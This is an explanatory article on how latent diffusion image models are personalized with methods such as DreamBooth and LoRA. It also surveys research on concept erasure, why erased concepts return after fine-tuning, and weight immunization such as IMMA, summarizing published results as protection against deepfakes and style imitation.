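# Protecting image and voice generators against malicious fine-tuning and imitation

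## How image models are adapted, and where a defence can act

An image generator is a machine-learning model that turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. A voice generator turns text into speech, often in the voice of a particular speaker. Both store what they have learned in their weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to the model. Others publish the weights, so anyone can download, run and change the model. Well-known image models with open weights include Stable Diffusion, first released in 2022, and the FLUX family from the German company Black Forest Labs.

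People change such models all the time, mostly for harmless reasons. Fine-tuning, or further training on a small set of pictures, can teach the released model (the base model) to draw somebody's dog or follow a publisher's house style. It can also teach the model to produce nudity, sexual deepfakes of real people or passable imitations of a living illustrator's work. *IMMA* (Zheng and Yeh, 2023) uses the term "malicious adaptation" for fine-tuning that makes a model generate harmful or unauthorized content.

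Some defences against malicious fine-tuning and imitation alter the generator's weights before release. Others alter photographs, artworks or recordings before their owners publish them, or deal with the files that circulate afterwards. The scope of each defence depends on how the generator works and which of its parameters an adaptation changes.

### The parts of a latent diffusion model

A diffusion model makes an image by starting with random noise and removing it a little at a time. Early versions worked directly on pixels, and training the strongest often took hundreds of GPU days. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) instead ran this process on a compressed version of the image, called the latent. Stable Diffusion follows their design, which has a few separate components.

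An autoencoder consists of an encoder, which compresses an image $x$ into a latent $z$, and a decoder, which turns a latent back into an image. At a compression factor of 8, for instance, a 512 by 512 pixel image becomes a 64 by 64 grid. A text encoder $\tau_\theta$ splits the prompt $y$ into tokens (words or pieces of words) and converts them into a list of vectors. The denoising network $\epsilon_\theta$ takes a noisy latent, the current step number and the text vectors, and estimates the noise. In Stable Diffusion, this network is a U-Net, a stack of mostly convolutional layers that shrinks the grid and then expands it again.

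Text enters the U-Net through cross-attention layers, which compute

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V .$$

The queries $Q$ come from the image features, while the keys $K$ and values $V$ come from the text vectors. The length of a query or key vector is $d$. Each position in the picture gets a matching score for every token and takes in a mixture of the tokens' values, weighted by those scores. An artist's name in a prompt affects the picture through these layers, so several defences target them.

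Training takes an image with its caption, encodes the image, draws a random step $t$, adds the corresponding amount of noise $\epsilon$ to get $z_t$, and has the network estimate what was added. The loss is the expected squared error between the added and the predicted noise:

$$L=\mathbb{E}_{z,\,y,\,\epsilon\sim\mathcal{N}(0,1),\,t}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\tau_\theta(y))\rVert_2^2\,\right].$$

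The usual adaptation methods minimize this loss, or a close variant, on the attacker's own pictures. Many defences try to keep it high. Zheng and Yeh look for starting weights that keep the adaptation loss high on a chosen concept. Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Anti-Aesthetics*, describe earlier protections for photographs as attempts to maximize the original training loss.

Newer generators such as Stable Diffusion 3, FLUX.1 and Qwen-Image replace the U-Net with a diffusion transformer (*TIDE*, 2026), and most current models join image and text tokens into one sequence. According to *FLUX.1 Kontext* (Batifol, Diagne and colleagues, 2025), FLUX.1 first uses "double stream" blocks, which keep separate weights for text and image but compute attention over both together. It then processes the combined sequence through 38 "single stream" blocks with shared weights, discards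 the text tokens and decodes the image. The text vectors therefore change from layer to layer, whereas in the older design they stay fixed and information flows only from text to image. The training target also changes slightly, to the difference between the noise and the clean latent, called the velocity, but the loss is still a squared error.

FLUX.2 departs further from Stable Diffusion. Black Forest Labs' announcement, *FLUX.2* (2025), describes a latent space retrained from scratch and a 24-billion-parameter vision-language model coupled to the transformer. Such models are also no longer too large for home computers. Tom's Hardware's *Alibaba claims new Qwen Image 2.1 AI model beats Google Nano Banana* reports that Qwen Image 2.1, an open-weight model with a 7-billion-parameter image component, runs on a graphics card as old as the RTX 3090.

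Researchers have tested most of the defences only on Stable Diffusion's U-Net. IMMA, for example, alters only the cross-attention layers, and FLUX has no separate cross-attention layers. Noise computed against one autoencoder may also have to work against a different one in a newer model. The defences may well carry over, but this needs to be tested. Adaptation methods carry over more easily, since at least one of them, LoRA, applies to almost any weight matrix.

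### Textual Inversion, DreamBooth and LoRA

Teaching a model one person, object or style from a few example images goes by the name of personalization. The lightest method is Textual Inversion, which Gal, Alaluf and colleagues (2022), in *An Image is Worth One Word*, introduced. The user supplies three to five pictures and a placeholder word, $S_*$. Every word in the text encoder's vocabulary has an embedding, a vector that stands for it inside the model, and the method trains only the embedding $v_*$ of the new word:

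$$v_*=\arg\min_{v}\;\mathbb{E}_{z,\,y,\,\epsilon,\,t}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\tau_\theta(y))\rVert_2^2\,\right],$$

where the captions $y$ are neutral phrases such as "A photo of $S_*$". The rest of the model stays as it was, and the resulting file holds little more than one vector. That is also the method's limit. A new word can only call up what the frozen weights are already able to draw, so when Textual Inversion does recover a subject, the ability to depict it was there beforehand.

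*DreamBooth* (Ruiz, Li and colleagues, 2022) changes the weights themselves. It also starts from three to five pictures, and captions each one with a rare token plus the name of the class, as in "a [V] dog". Fine-tuning all layers of the model gave the closest likenesses, though the name DreamBooth now covers lighter versions that train only some of them. Fine-tuning every layer on so few pictures has two side effects. The model starts to draw the particular dog when a user asks for any dog, an effect called language drift, and it tends to repeat the poses in the training pictures.

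Their remedy is a second term in the loss. Before fine-tuning, the unmodified base model generates a set of ordinary pictures for the prompt "a dog". Fine-tuning then minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)\rVert_2^2\right]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \epsilon'-\epsilon_\theta(z'_{t'},t',c_{\mathrm{pr}})\rVert_2^2\right],$$

here in the noise-prediction form that Wang and colleagues use. The left-hand term concerns the user's pictures with their caption $c$. The right-hand one, the prior-preservation term, concerns the generated pictures with the plain class caption $c_{\mathrm{pr}}$, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. In a test on 15 subjects the extra term cut the similarity between random members of the class and the specific subject from 0.664 to 0.493, at the cost of a slightly weaker likeness.

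The training took about five minutes on a single A100, a data-centre graphics processor. The output is a complete model; *Text-image guided Diffusion Model for generating Deepfake celebrity interactions* (2023) lists a checkpoint file together with the text encoder, U-Net and autoencoder. Ruiz and colleagues asked 72 people which of two images better reproduced the subject, and DreamBooth beat Textual Inversion by 68% to 22%, with the rest undecided. Their 30 test subjects were objects and animals such as backpacks, sunglasses, dogs and cats, so the margin is weak evidence about human faces.

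LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, solves the problem of file size. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, devised it for language models. It leaves a weight matrix $W_0$ frozen and learns a correction made of two thin matrices:

$$W=W_0+BA,\qquad B\in\mathbb{R}^{d\times r},\quad A\in\mathbb{R}^{r\times k},$$

where the rank $r$ is much smaller than $d$ or $k$. Take a matrix of 768 by 768, which has 589,824 entries. At rank 8, $B$ has 768 × 8 = 6,144 entries and $A$ has 8 × 768 = 6,144, which makes 12,288 trained values, about 2% of the full matrix. $B$ starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the base model's behaviour.

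LoRA determines only which numbers may change during training, so people often combine it with DreamBooth's pictures, captions and loss. Training produces an adapter, a small file of extra weights that does nothing without its base model. On the language model GPT-3, Hu and colleagues shrank the file for one task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A user can swap adapters in and out, or permanently add $BA$ to $W_0$ so that the merged model runs as fast as the original. Adapters are easy to share because they are small, and most personalization now circulates in this form. The Hugging Face page for FLUX.2 [dev], the open-weight version of FLUX.2, has listed 65 adapters and 26 full fine-tunes.

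Some personalization methods need no training, because a zero-shot encoder extracts an identity or style from a reference picture and feeds it to the generator.

### Who can act, and when

A developer can act before release, and any changes it makes to the weights are present in every copy. It can filter the training data, edit the weights so that the model stops generating a chosen concept (concept erasure), or change them so that fine-tuning toward a chosen harmful concept works badly (model immunization). Black Forest Labs' model card, *FLUX.2-dev*, illustrates current practice. The company filtered sexual content and known child abuse images out of the training data, with help from the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity. It then ran several rounds of safety fine-tuning and commissioned a final outside test with about 2,800 prompts, which used text and uploaded images. In that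 test, the model resisted abuse better than leading open-weight rivals. The company does not mention testing the model after someone else has fine-tuned it.

A developer who acts early must guess which concepts will need protection, and a method like IMMA needs pictures of each concept as input. That is feasible for a famous painter but hardly for every private person whose photographs are online. The developer also cannot recall a model after releasing it. Hugging Face has shown more than 320,000 downloads of FLUX.2 [dev] in a single month, and publishing a safer version later does not change the copies people already have.

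The person in the photograph, or the artist, can act before publication by adding a protective perturbation, a small change meant to spoil any model that learns from the file. Wang and colleagues write the protected image as $x+\delta$, clipped to the valid range of pixel values, with $\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\eta$, so no pixel value changes by more than the perturbation budget $\eta$. The defender cannot know which model the attacker will use, so they compute the perturbation on a surrogate model instead.

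Zheng and Yeh object that this approach puts the burden on the people who need protection, and they would rather place it on whoever releases the model. The objection is fair, but the two approaches also cover different people, since a perturbation can protect someone the developer has never heard of. However, perturbing new pictures does not protect the older ones that most people already have in circulation, and an attacker needs only a handful.

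Hosting platforms are the last point where a defence can act. They can delete harmful adapters (a later section gives counts) and block new uploads, but they cannot control an adapter that someone trains at home and never uploads.

Licences and safety filters have no "real enforcing power", according to Zheng and Yeh. Stable Diffusion's users agree not to use the software to harm others, and many releases ship with a filter that blocks explicit images. The filter is a separate program that inspects the prompt or the finished picture. A company can keep it running on its own server, where users cannot reach it, but anyone who runs the model on their own machine can turn it off, and the weights generate the same images without it. A licence gives a developer grounds to act against a business with a name and address, but someone making deepfakes under a pseudonym loses nothing by breaking it.

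The terms for FLUX.2 [dev] bear this out. They require filters or manual review. Black Forest Labs says it may approach "known deployers" at random to check compliance, and that it sends takedown requests to sites that misuse its models. These measures may well discipline companies, but they cannot reach users nobody knows about.

### How researchers score a defence

Papers on these defences rely on a small set of automatic measures.

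| Measure | What it computes | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP similarity | Cosine similarity between embeddings from CLIP, a network that learned from captioned images; it compares two images, or an image and a prompt | Higher is closer |
| DINO similarity | The same for two images, with embeddings from DINO, a network that learned from images without labels | Higher is closer |
| LPIPS | Distance between two images in a neural network's features, fitted to human judgements of likeness | Lower is closer |
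| FID | Distance between the feature statistics of a set of generated images and a set of real ones | Lower is more realistic as a set |
| Face-match score | Similarity between the face-recognition embeddings of a generated and a real face | Higher suggests the same person |
| NudeNet count | Number of exposed body parts that the detector NudeNet marks in a batch of images | Lower means less detected nudity |

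Every such score depends on the attack budget, which is the data, training steps and computing power that the researchers gave the attacker. A defence that works against a few minutes of training on four pictures may fail against several hours of training on forty.

The similarity scores need careful interpretation. CLIP was not built to tell apart two subjects that fit the same description, such as two different yellow clocks, so Ruiz and colleagues preferred DINO. But the usable range of DINO scores is narrow. Real photographs of the same subject averaged only 0.774 against one another, while DreamBooth on Stable Diffusion reached 0.668 and Textual Inversion 0.569. Even that gap of about 0.1 between the two methods accompanied the lopsided preference among the 72 viewers.

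A low score also doesn't show what went wrong with the picture. The output may be noise, a clean picture of the wrong subject, or only a slightly worse likeness. Ruiz and colleagues got low scores without any defence. When they trained on five subjects with a wrong class word, such as "can" for a backpack, DINO similarity fell from 0.744 to 0.454, and some of the backpacks came out cylindrical.

For someone facing a sexual deepfake, noise or a stranger's face would count as protection, but a slightly worse likeness would not, because friends and colleagues would still recognize the person. Wang and colleagues treat worse image quality as a sign of better protection, though they also want the identity to fade. Image quality can drop without hiding the identity, as in a blotchy, badly lit portrait of someone who is still recognizable.

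## How concepts are erased from a model, and how fine-tuning brings them back

After training an image model, a developer may decide that it should not draw nudity or imitate a particular painter. Retraining it on a cleaned dataset would cost as much as the original training run. Concept erasure, which edits the trained weights instead, is cheaper. Users cannot switch the edit off as they can a safety filter, but they can fine-tune the model, which may undo the edit even if no one intends it to.

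*Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Aladawi, Alam and Karray, 2026) lists three usual requirements for erasing a concept: the model should not draw the concept when a prompt names it, should not draw it when a prompt uses a synonym, and should draw everything else as well as before. A developer can check all three on the day of release, but none of them covers what happens after someone trains the model further.

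### Steering away from a concept, or rerouting its name

ESD, which Rohit Gandikota and colleagues published in 2023, fine-tunes a model against its own noise predictions. A diffusion model can estimate the noise in a latent with a prompt or with an empty prompt, and the difference between the two estimates is the direction in which the prompt pushes the picture. Image generators normally exaggerate this difference so that pictures follow their prompts closely, a technique called guidance. ESD reverses it. It keeps a frozen copy of the original model, with weights $\theta^*$, and computes a new target for the concept $c_f$ that the developer wants to erase:

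$$\epsilon_{\text{target}}=\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t,\varnothing)-\eta\left[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t,c_f)-\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t,\varnothing)\right].$$

Here $\varnothing$ is the empty prompt and $\eta$ sets the strength of the erasure. Training moves the edited model's prediction for the concept, $\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c_f)$, towards this target. Suppose the frozen copy predicts 0.2 at one position in the latent with the empty prompt, and 0.5 with the prompt "Van Gogh". With $\eta=1$ the target is 0.2 − (0.5 − 0.2) = −0.1, so the name now pushes the picture away from Van Gogh's style. The developer needs no paintings by Van Gogh, because the frozen copy supplies the training signal.

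ESD has two main versions. ESD-x trains only the cross-attention layers, where text enters the U-Net, and so mostly changes how the model responds to particular words. ESD-u trains the other layers and suppresses the concept more broadly.

UCE, which Gandikota published with a partly different team in 2024, involves no training steps at all. It recalculates the matrices that turn text vectors into keys and values in the cross-attention layers. Take one such matrix, $W_0$. For each concept to erase, with text vector $c_i$, the developer chooses a replacement with vector $c_i^*$, and also lists concepts $c_j$ that should stay as they are. UCE then looks for the matrix $W$ that minimizes

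$$\sum_i\lVert Wc_i-W_0c_i^*\rVert_2^2+\sum_j\lVert Wc_j-W_0c_j\rVert_2^2 .$$

This is an ordinary least-squares problem. Setting its derivative to zero gives the answer in one step:

$$W=\Big(\sum_i W_0c_i^*c_i^{T}+\sum_j W_0c_jc_j^{T}\Big)\Big(\sum_i c_ic_i^{T}+\sum_j c_jc_j^{T}\Big)^{-1}.$$

*Unstable Unlearning* (Suriyakumar, Alur et al., 2024) gives the example of a celebrity whose name UCE maps to "a Person". After the edit, the name produces roughly the same keys and values as the generic phrase, and the model draws somebody else. If the celebrity's vector closely resembles one on the protected list, the two sums conflict, and the edit is a compromise between them. The rest of the U-Net does not change, so it keeps whatever it has learned about the celebrity's face.

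Later methods combine or refine these ideas. MACE erases many concepts at once by making a closed-form edit to the model's weights for the words around each concept and using LoRA training to suppress the model's attention to the concept itself. SalUn finds the weights that most influence the concept and fine-tunes only those. Receler inserts small adapters and trains them against prompts designed to bring the concept back.

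### Whether the knowledge is gone

A model that draws a tree when prompted with "a golf ball" may have lost the ability to draw golf balls, or only the connection between the phrase and the picture. In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) call the first destruction-based removal and the second guidance-based avoidance. To tell the two apart, they erased ten objects and three art styles from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and tried to make the concepts reappear without retraining the weights.

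One probe, Textual Inversion, learns a new word that can only call up what the model can already draw. Another runs the first 10 of 50 denoising steps on the original model and the rest on the edited model. The results below include two other erasure methods: gradient ascent, which directly lowers the likelihood of the concept, and STEREO, which searches for prompts that still produce the concept and trains against them. Each figure is the percentage of images in which a classifier recognized the concept.

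| Method | Ordinary prompt | Textual Inversion | Completing a half-finished picture | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4 | 71.2 | 62.1 | 75.0 |
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 65.9 | 54.8 | 71.3 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 31.8 | 36.9 | 70.4 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 6.3 | 21.2 | 52.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 0.6 | 3.2 | 52.2 |

With ordinary prompts, all five methods appear to work. Textual Inversion reveals sharp differences between them, with UCE and ESD-x leaving most of the knowledge in place. Gradient ascent and STEREO come much closer to removing it, but the damaged models draw unrelated concepts recognizably only about half the time. Companies are unlikely to build products on such models.

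Completing a half-finished picture is weaker evidence that a concept survives than Textual Inversion is, because the original model has already determined part of the composition and the edited model may only be adding details. Still, the result raises doubts about STEREO, which had previously seemed to erase the concept almost completely. Similarly, a model edited with the Task Vector method resisted Textual Inversion well (6.2%) but could still recognizably fill in a masked part of Van Gogh's *Starry Night*, which shows that a model can pass one test and still fail another.

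Lu and colleagues also added random noise during generation, which contains no information about what to draw. The erased concept reappeared in 30.7% of cases for ESD-x and 27.7% for ESD-u, compared with 1.1% for STEREO. They ran this test several times per prompt and kept the image closest to the concept, so an ordinary user would see the concept less often than these rates.

### Return after harmless fine-tuning

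None of these probes changes the weights, but fine-tuning does. Suriyakumar and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning on harmless data, with no harmful aim, undoes an erasure. Using seven methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, they erased 100 celebrities, three kinds of object (cars, ships and birds), the film character Iron Man, or four kinds of unsafe content (self-harm, hate, violence and harassment). They then fine-tuned each model for 1,000 steps on other material of the same sort. For the celebrities, this was 250 images of ten people not on the erased list.

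The table gives the percentage of test images in which an automatic classifier detected the erased concept, before and after fine-tuning. EraseDiff treats erasing a concept and preserving the rest as two nested optimization problems.

| Method | Celebrities | Objects | Unsafe content |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4 → 95.0 | 19.2 → 99.0 | 54.7 → 84.0 |
| EraseDiff | 0.0 → 69.3 | 0.2 → 99.5 | 31.7 → 87.6 |
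| SalUn | 36.3 → 93.9 | 83.1 → 91.3 | 84.0 → 87.2 |
| MACE | 4.2 → 39.1 | 4.5 → 3.3 | 27.5 → 31.9 |
| UCE | 0.1 → 0.4 | 2.3 → 3.0 | 64.9 → 67.0 |

Fine-tuning almost completely reversed the erasure of objects by ESD and EraseDiff. It reversed some of MACE's erasure of celebrities but none of its erasure of objects. It barely reversed UCE's erasure, even though Suriyakumar and colleagues tested UCE harder than the other methods by updating all the weights, after fine-tuning with LoRA had brought nothing back.

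UCE looks stable on unsafe content only because the erasure hardly worked, with about two thirds of the images still unsafe before fine-tuning. This is unsurprising because UCE redirects particular words, such as a celebrity's name, and many prompts that never mention violence can still produce a violent picture. SalUn had also failed to erase the objects before fine-tuning. Iron Man returned less often than the celebrities, in 10% of images for ESD and 37% for EraseDiff, but that test used only five prompts.

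Results on Stable Diffusion 2.1 were similar for the three methods tested there. With ESD, the share of recognizable celebrities rose from 29.1% to 92.9%, and the share of unsafe images rose from 15.5% to 78.0%. With UCE, the share of recognizable celebrities stayed below 1%.

An erased concept can also reappear when the user prompts for something else. When Suriyakumar and colleagues prompted some of the fine-tuned models for an airplane, which had not been erased, the models generated the erased concept, a car. They saw this with ESD, UCE, MACE and a method called SDD on at least one set of objects. This would be the most worrying form of concept return for unsafe content, because the user would have neither trained the model on such material nor asked for it.

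The fine-tuning data was somewhat related to the erased concepts, however. The celebrity models were fine-tuned on pictures of other celebrities, with captions such as "A portrait of [name]", and the test prompts included the same phrase. Fine-tuning may partly have retaught the models to respond to such prompts with a recognizable famous face. Fine-tuning on landscapes might have a smaller effect.

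In *The Illusion of Unlearning*, George, Dasaraju and colleagues (2025) took a model from which golf balls had been erased and fine-tuned it on ten other concepts in turn, ranging from closely related ones such as golf clubs and tennis balls to more distant ones such as yoga mats and piano keyboards. For each concept, they made eight passes through 50 generated images. They told the image generator to leave out golf balls and used a classifier to remove any that still appeared, so the golf balls that returned probably did not come from the training images.

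The supplement to *The Illusion of Unlearning* inconsistently describes the ten concepts as moving both toward the erased concept and away from it. Aladawi and colleagues, who repeated the design, start with the closest concepts and move outward. The difference affects what it means for the erased concept to return early, because golf clubs and piano keyboards are very different starting points, but it does not affect the results after all ten concepts.

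By then, the models erased with ESD-u and SalUn drew recognizable golf balls in 54% and 46% of test images, both up from 0%. The rate reached 15% with MACE, 11% with UCE and 4% with Receler. When the erased concept was dogs, the rate rose from 18% to 100% with ESD but reached only 5% with UCE. George and colleagues conclude that erased concepts revive when users fine-tune a model. That conclusion is too broad for these results, because concepts came back readily after some erasures and hardly at all after others.

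Their scoring is too lenient in one respect, though. They count a concept as revived only if the classifier finds it in at least 30% of images and the CLIP score is within 0.02 of the original model's. The share of images in which the classifier found nudity rose from 0% to 61% for Receler and from 16% to 70% for MACE, yet both count as resistant because their CLIP scores stayed low. A CLIP score measures how well the picture matches the whole prompt. A parent whose child uses the model, or a company that runs it, cares whether the picture contains nudity, and by that measure both erasures failed.

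Aladawi and colleagues repeated the golf ball and Van Gogh tests in 2026, again on Stable Diffusion 1.4. After erasure with ESD-u, the golf ball returned at the first check, after just 50 new images, and Van Gogh's style returned at the sixth. With ESD-x, the golf ball returned at the fourth check and Van Gogh's style did not return. Receler kept both concepts erased. UCE kept Van Gogh's style erased, but it failed to erase the golf ball from the start, with 80% of images still showing one. George and colleagues had measured 1% for the same method, concept and base model. Aladawi and colleagues suspect that differences in settings and in the format of the text vectors explain the gap. A developer therefore cannot assume that a published erasure figure will hold for its own copy of a model.

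*Safety Alignment Backfires* (2024) also found that suppressed harmful content can reappear after fine-tuning on harmless data, even with very few training steps or images. The effect is stronger when the data resemble the erased concept. *Towards Resilient Safety-driven Unlearning for Diffusion Models against Downstream Fine-tuning* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) likewise found leading erasure methods fragile, and a later section covers its remedy. Some companies keep their weights private but let customers fine-tune the model through an online service, and fine-tuning on harmless pictures can weaken the safety training there too.

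### Deliberate relearning and repeated deletion

A malicious user can restore an erased concept more easily than the harmless users above, because they can train on pictures of it. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2024) point out in *Leveraging Catastrophic Forgetting to Develop Safe Diffusion Models against Malicious Finetuning* that malicious fine-tuning can make a model produce harmful images again even after its developer has erased concepts or cleaned the training data. This is unsurprising, given how little it takes to bring some concepts back by accident. The next section includes Zheng and Yeh's measurements of how well IMMA slows relearning.

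A method's resistance to benign fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence that it will resist an attacker. UCE, for example, makes a celebrity's name produce a generic person. Fine-tuning on other people's portraits does not train the model to link the name to the celebrity's face again, but fine-tuning on the celebrity's own portraits does. An attacker using DreamBooth would not need the old name, because DreamBooth ties the face to a new, rare word that the edit did not change.

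Erased concepts may also return when nobody fine-tunes the model for a new purpose. A developer that receives repeated removal requests will edit the same model many times, and each edit may disturb the earlier ones. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Sequential Reappearance in Diffusion Data-Point Unlearning*, tested this for individual training images. This task is narrower than erasing a concept, because the model should stop reproducing one particular photograph but may still generate faces in general.

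In one experiment, researchers deleted 300 pictures, one after another, from a model trained on CelebA-HQ, a set of celebrity portraits. They used a copy-detection score to check whether the model could still reproduce each picture, first right after its deletion and again at the end. With EraseDiff, the model could again reproduce 54% of the pictures that had at first passed as forgotten. With SISS, a method designed for single images, it could reproduce 8%. Both figures were much lower after only 50 deletions, at 12% for EraseDiff and 2% for SISS.

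EraseDiff also made the model's images much worse. Its FID, where lower is better, rose from 74 after 50 deletions to 135 after 300, compared with about 22 for SISS. So a model can become bad at generating faces and still reproduce a particular photograph that its developer deleted.

These experiments do not show how often whole concepts reappear under repeated erasure, but Kim and colleagues cite earlier work in which artistic styles reappeared when researchers erased several in a row, so the problem is not limited to single images. A company that handles removal requests from artists or private individuals should therefore retest all earlier erasures after each new one.

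### Why erased concepts come back

Fine-tuning can probably bring erased concepts back because much of the knowledge was never removed. Erasure blocks the usual way of reaching it, and fine-tuning opens another. The probes by Lu and colleagues directly support the idea that the knowledge survives erasure, and experiments on image classifiers, which only label pictures, support it indirectly. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) made classifiers forget particular training images until accuracy on those images fell to around 50%. Fine-tuning only on the images the classifiers were supposed to remember then raised accuracy on the forgotten ones to nearly 100%. Another paper, *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, reports that a simple linear readout of a classifier's internal features recovers close to the original accuracy after unlearning, so unlearning had changed the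 classifier's answers far more than its internal features.

Leftover knowledge cannot be the whole explanation, though, because concepts can return more slowly after a method that leaves more of it behind. With Textual Inversion, the classifier recognized the erased concept in 71% of images after UCE and in 32% after ESD-u, yet UCE is among the most stable methods under benign fine-tuning and ESD-u is among the least.

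Aladawi and colleagues attribute this to where each method edits the model. ESD-u changes weights throughout the U-Net that ordinary fine-tuning also updates, so new training easily overwrites the erasure. ESD-x changes only the cross-attention layers, which breaks the link between word and picture but leaves the visual knowledge elsewhere intact. The researchers argue that fine-tuning struggles to restore this link, which fits the Van Gogh result. But they explain the golf ball's return after ESD-x by saying that fine-tuning needs only to restore the link, and the same edit can hardly account for both outcomes.

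They also suggest that a style is spread over many parts of the network and takes more training to recover, while an object is more concentrated. That could reconcile the two cases, but one painter and one kind of ball are weak evidence.

The results of Suriyakumar and colleagues also suggest that the location of the edited weights doesn't fully explain whether an erased concept returns. In their main comparison, ESD edited the cross-attention layers, as UCE does, but the erased celebrities still came back. Letting ESD edit all the weights reduced the return only slightly. They conjecture that UCE's erasure lasts because it maps the concept directly to a more general one. This is consistent with UCE's formula, which sets what the name should produce, whereas ESD adjusts the weights gradually until the pictures look different.

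A related explanation is that erasure changes the weights too little. If the edited model is still close to the original, a little fine-tuning may be enough to restore the concept. This is consistent with how quickly some concepts return. In one test with MACE, ten erased celebrities began to reappear after only 20 fine-tuning steps. Siddiqui and colleagues use a similar idea to protect classifiers, regularizing the weights during unlearning. For image generators the evidence is circumstantial, and UCE is again hard to reconcile with the explanation, since it changes only a small part of the network but resists fine-tuning well.

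The remaining explanation is that the erased concept overlaps with whatever the user trains on. A golf ball shares its shape, colour and surface with many other things, so training on those may strengthen the same features. *Safety Alignment Backfires* supports this explanation, finding that training on similar data brings back more of what was erased. Aladawi and colleagues also provide support, because their defence against concept return worked better when built around things that look like golf balls, such as pearls and eggs, than around other sports balls.

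Suriyakumar and colleagues give the idea a mathematical form in a much simplified diffusion model, where a single matrix $W$ predicts the noise. Let $\mathcal{C}$ be the directions that encode the erased concept and $\mathcal{S}$ the directions in which the fine-tuning data push the weights. After a perfect erasure $W$ has no component in $\mathcal{C}$. They derive a minimum for the change $\Delta W$ that fine-tuning makes there:

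$$\lVert P_{\mathcal{C}}\Delta W\rVert_F\;\ge\;\frac{2\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\sqrt{\gamma}}{\alpha_t\lambda+(1-\alpha_t)} .$$

$P_{\mathcal{C}}$ gives the part of the change that lies in $\mathcal{C}$, and $\alpha_t$ is close to 1 when the picture contains little noise. $\gamma$ is the overlap between $\mathcal{S}$ and $\mathcal{C}$, and $\lambda$ is the largest variance of the fine-tuning images along the erased directions. A smaller $\lambda$ makes the fraction larger, so images that hardly vary along the erased directions can still move the weights a long way if $\mathcal{S}$ and $\mathcal{C}$ overlap.

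They conclude that some return is inevitable whenever the overlap is not zero, but their formula does not guarantee this. They define $\gamma$ as the smallest eigenvalue of $P_{\mathcal{S}}P_{\mathcal{C}}P_{\mathcal{S}}$, which is zero if the fine-tuning data miss even one direction, however much $\mathcal{S}$ and $\mathcal{C}$ overlap elsewhere. The minimum return is then also zero. Their model also has no prompts or layers, so it cannot explain why UCE and ESD behave so differently.

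### Filtered training data and newer models

If leftover knowledge is a large part of the problem, a model that was never trained on the concept should be safer. For Stable Diffusion 2.0, released in 2022, Stability AI used a classifier to remove explicit images from the training data. Black Forest Labs also filtered the training data for FLUX.2. Fine-tuning such a model has to add the concept because there is little to recover, and harmless fine-tuning is unlikely to add nudity.

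Filtering has less of an advantage against someone who deliberately adds the missing concept. A filtered model can still generate people, skin and poses, and DreamBooth can train a model to generate an unfamiliar dog from a handful of pictures. Pan and colleagues list data cleaning alongside erasure among the measures that malicious fine-tuning can overcome. Filters also miss some images, and they work better for broad categories than for individuals, because a developer can remove most explicit pictures from a dataset but can hardly find every photograph of every private person.

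It is hard to say how much better filtering works than erasure. A fair test would compare two otherwise identical models, one trained on filtered data and the other trained on all the data and then edited, after fine-tuning both in the same way. This would require at least one extra full training run. The results for Stable Diffusion 2.1 do not provide this comparison, because the unsafe content in that test was violence, hate, harassment and self-harm, while Stability AI's filter was aimed at explicit images.

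There is little evidence on newer models. George, Lu, Aladawi and their respective colleagues all used Stable Diffusion 1.4, and Suriyakumar and colleagues tested nothing later than version 2.1. These models are U-Nets from 2022. Some work on defences has included SDXL, a larger U-Net. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Your Unlearning Gives You Away* that researchers have extended erasure to Stable Diffusion 3, FLUX and video generators, but erasure in FLUX may or may not survive fine-tuning.

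UCE's good results are the hardest to reproduce on FLUX. UCE relies on fixed text vectors that influence the image through separate cross-attention layers. FLUX has neither, so there is no single place where a developer can redirect a name to a different concept.

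## Immunizing weights against a chosen concept

Fine-tuning can teach a model a concept that was previously erased from it. Model immunization is meant to make fine-tuning toward the chosen concept produce poor results, while fine-tuning toward anything else still works. A developer can combine the two by first erasing a painter's style and then immunizing the erased model against relearning it.

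"Goes badly" can mean that the attacker needs many more training steps than usual, or that no amount of training succeeds. Most published tests use short attacks, which make it very hard to distinguish these two outcomes.

### How IMMA works

Zheng and Yeh built IMMA around a simulated attack. They write the problem at two levels:

$$\max_{\theta\in\mathcal{S}}\;L_{\mathcal{A}}(x_I,c';\theta,\phi^{*})\quad\text{subject to}\quad\phi^{*}=\arg\min_{\phi}\;L_{\mathcal{A}}(x_A,c';\theta,\phi).$$

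$L_{\mathcal{A}}$ is the loss of the adaptation method $\mathcal{A}$, for example DreamBooth, and $c'$ is the harmful concept. The attacker trains $\phi$, which may be a LoRA adapter, the vector of a new word or some of the model's own weights. The defender trains $\theta$ only within a chosen subset $\mathcal{S}$; Zheng and Yeh use the cross-attention layers. $x_A$ and $x_I$ are separately drawn batches of images of the concept. The defender looks for weights that leave the loss as high as possible after the attacker has done their best to lower it.

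Solving the right-hand problem completely would mean running a whole attack for every small change to the weights. IMMA takes a single step of the attack instead, and each round looks like this:

1. Draw the two batches of pictures.
2. Inner step: move $\phi$ one gradient step in the direction that lowers the loss on $x_A$, starting from the $\phi$ of the previous round.
3. If the attack trains some of the model's own weights, copy their new values into the model.
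4. Outer step: move the cross-attention weights one gradient step in the direction that raises the loss on $x_I$.

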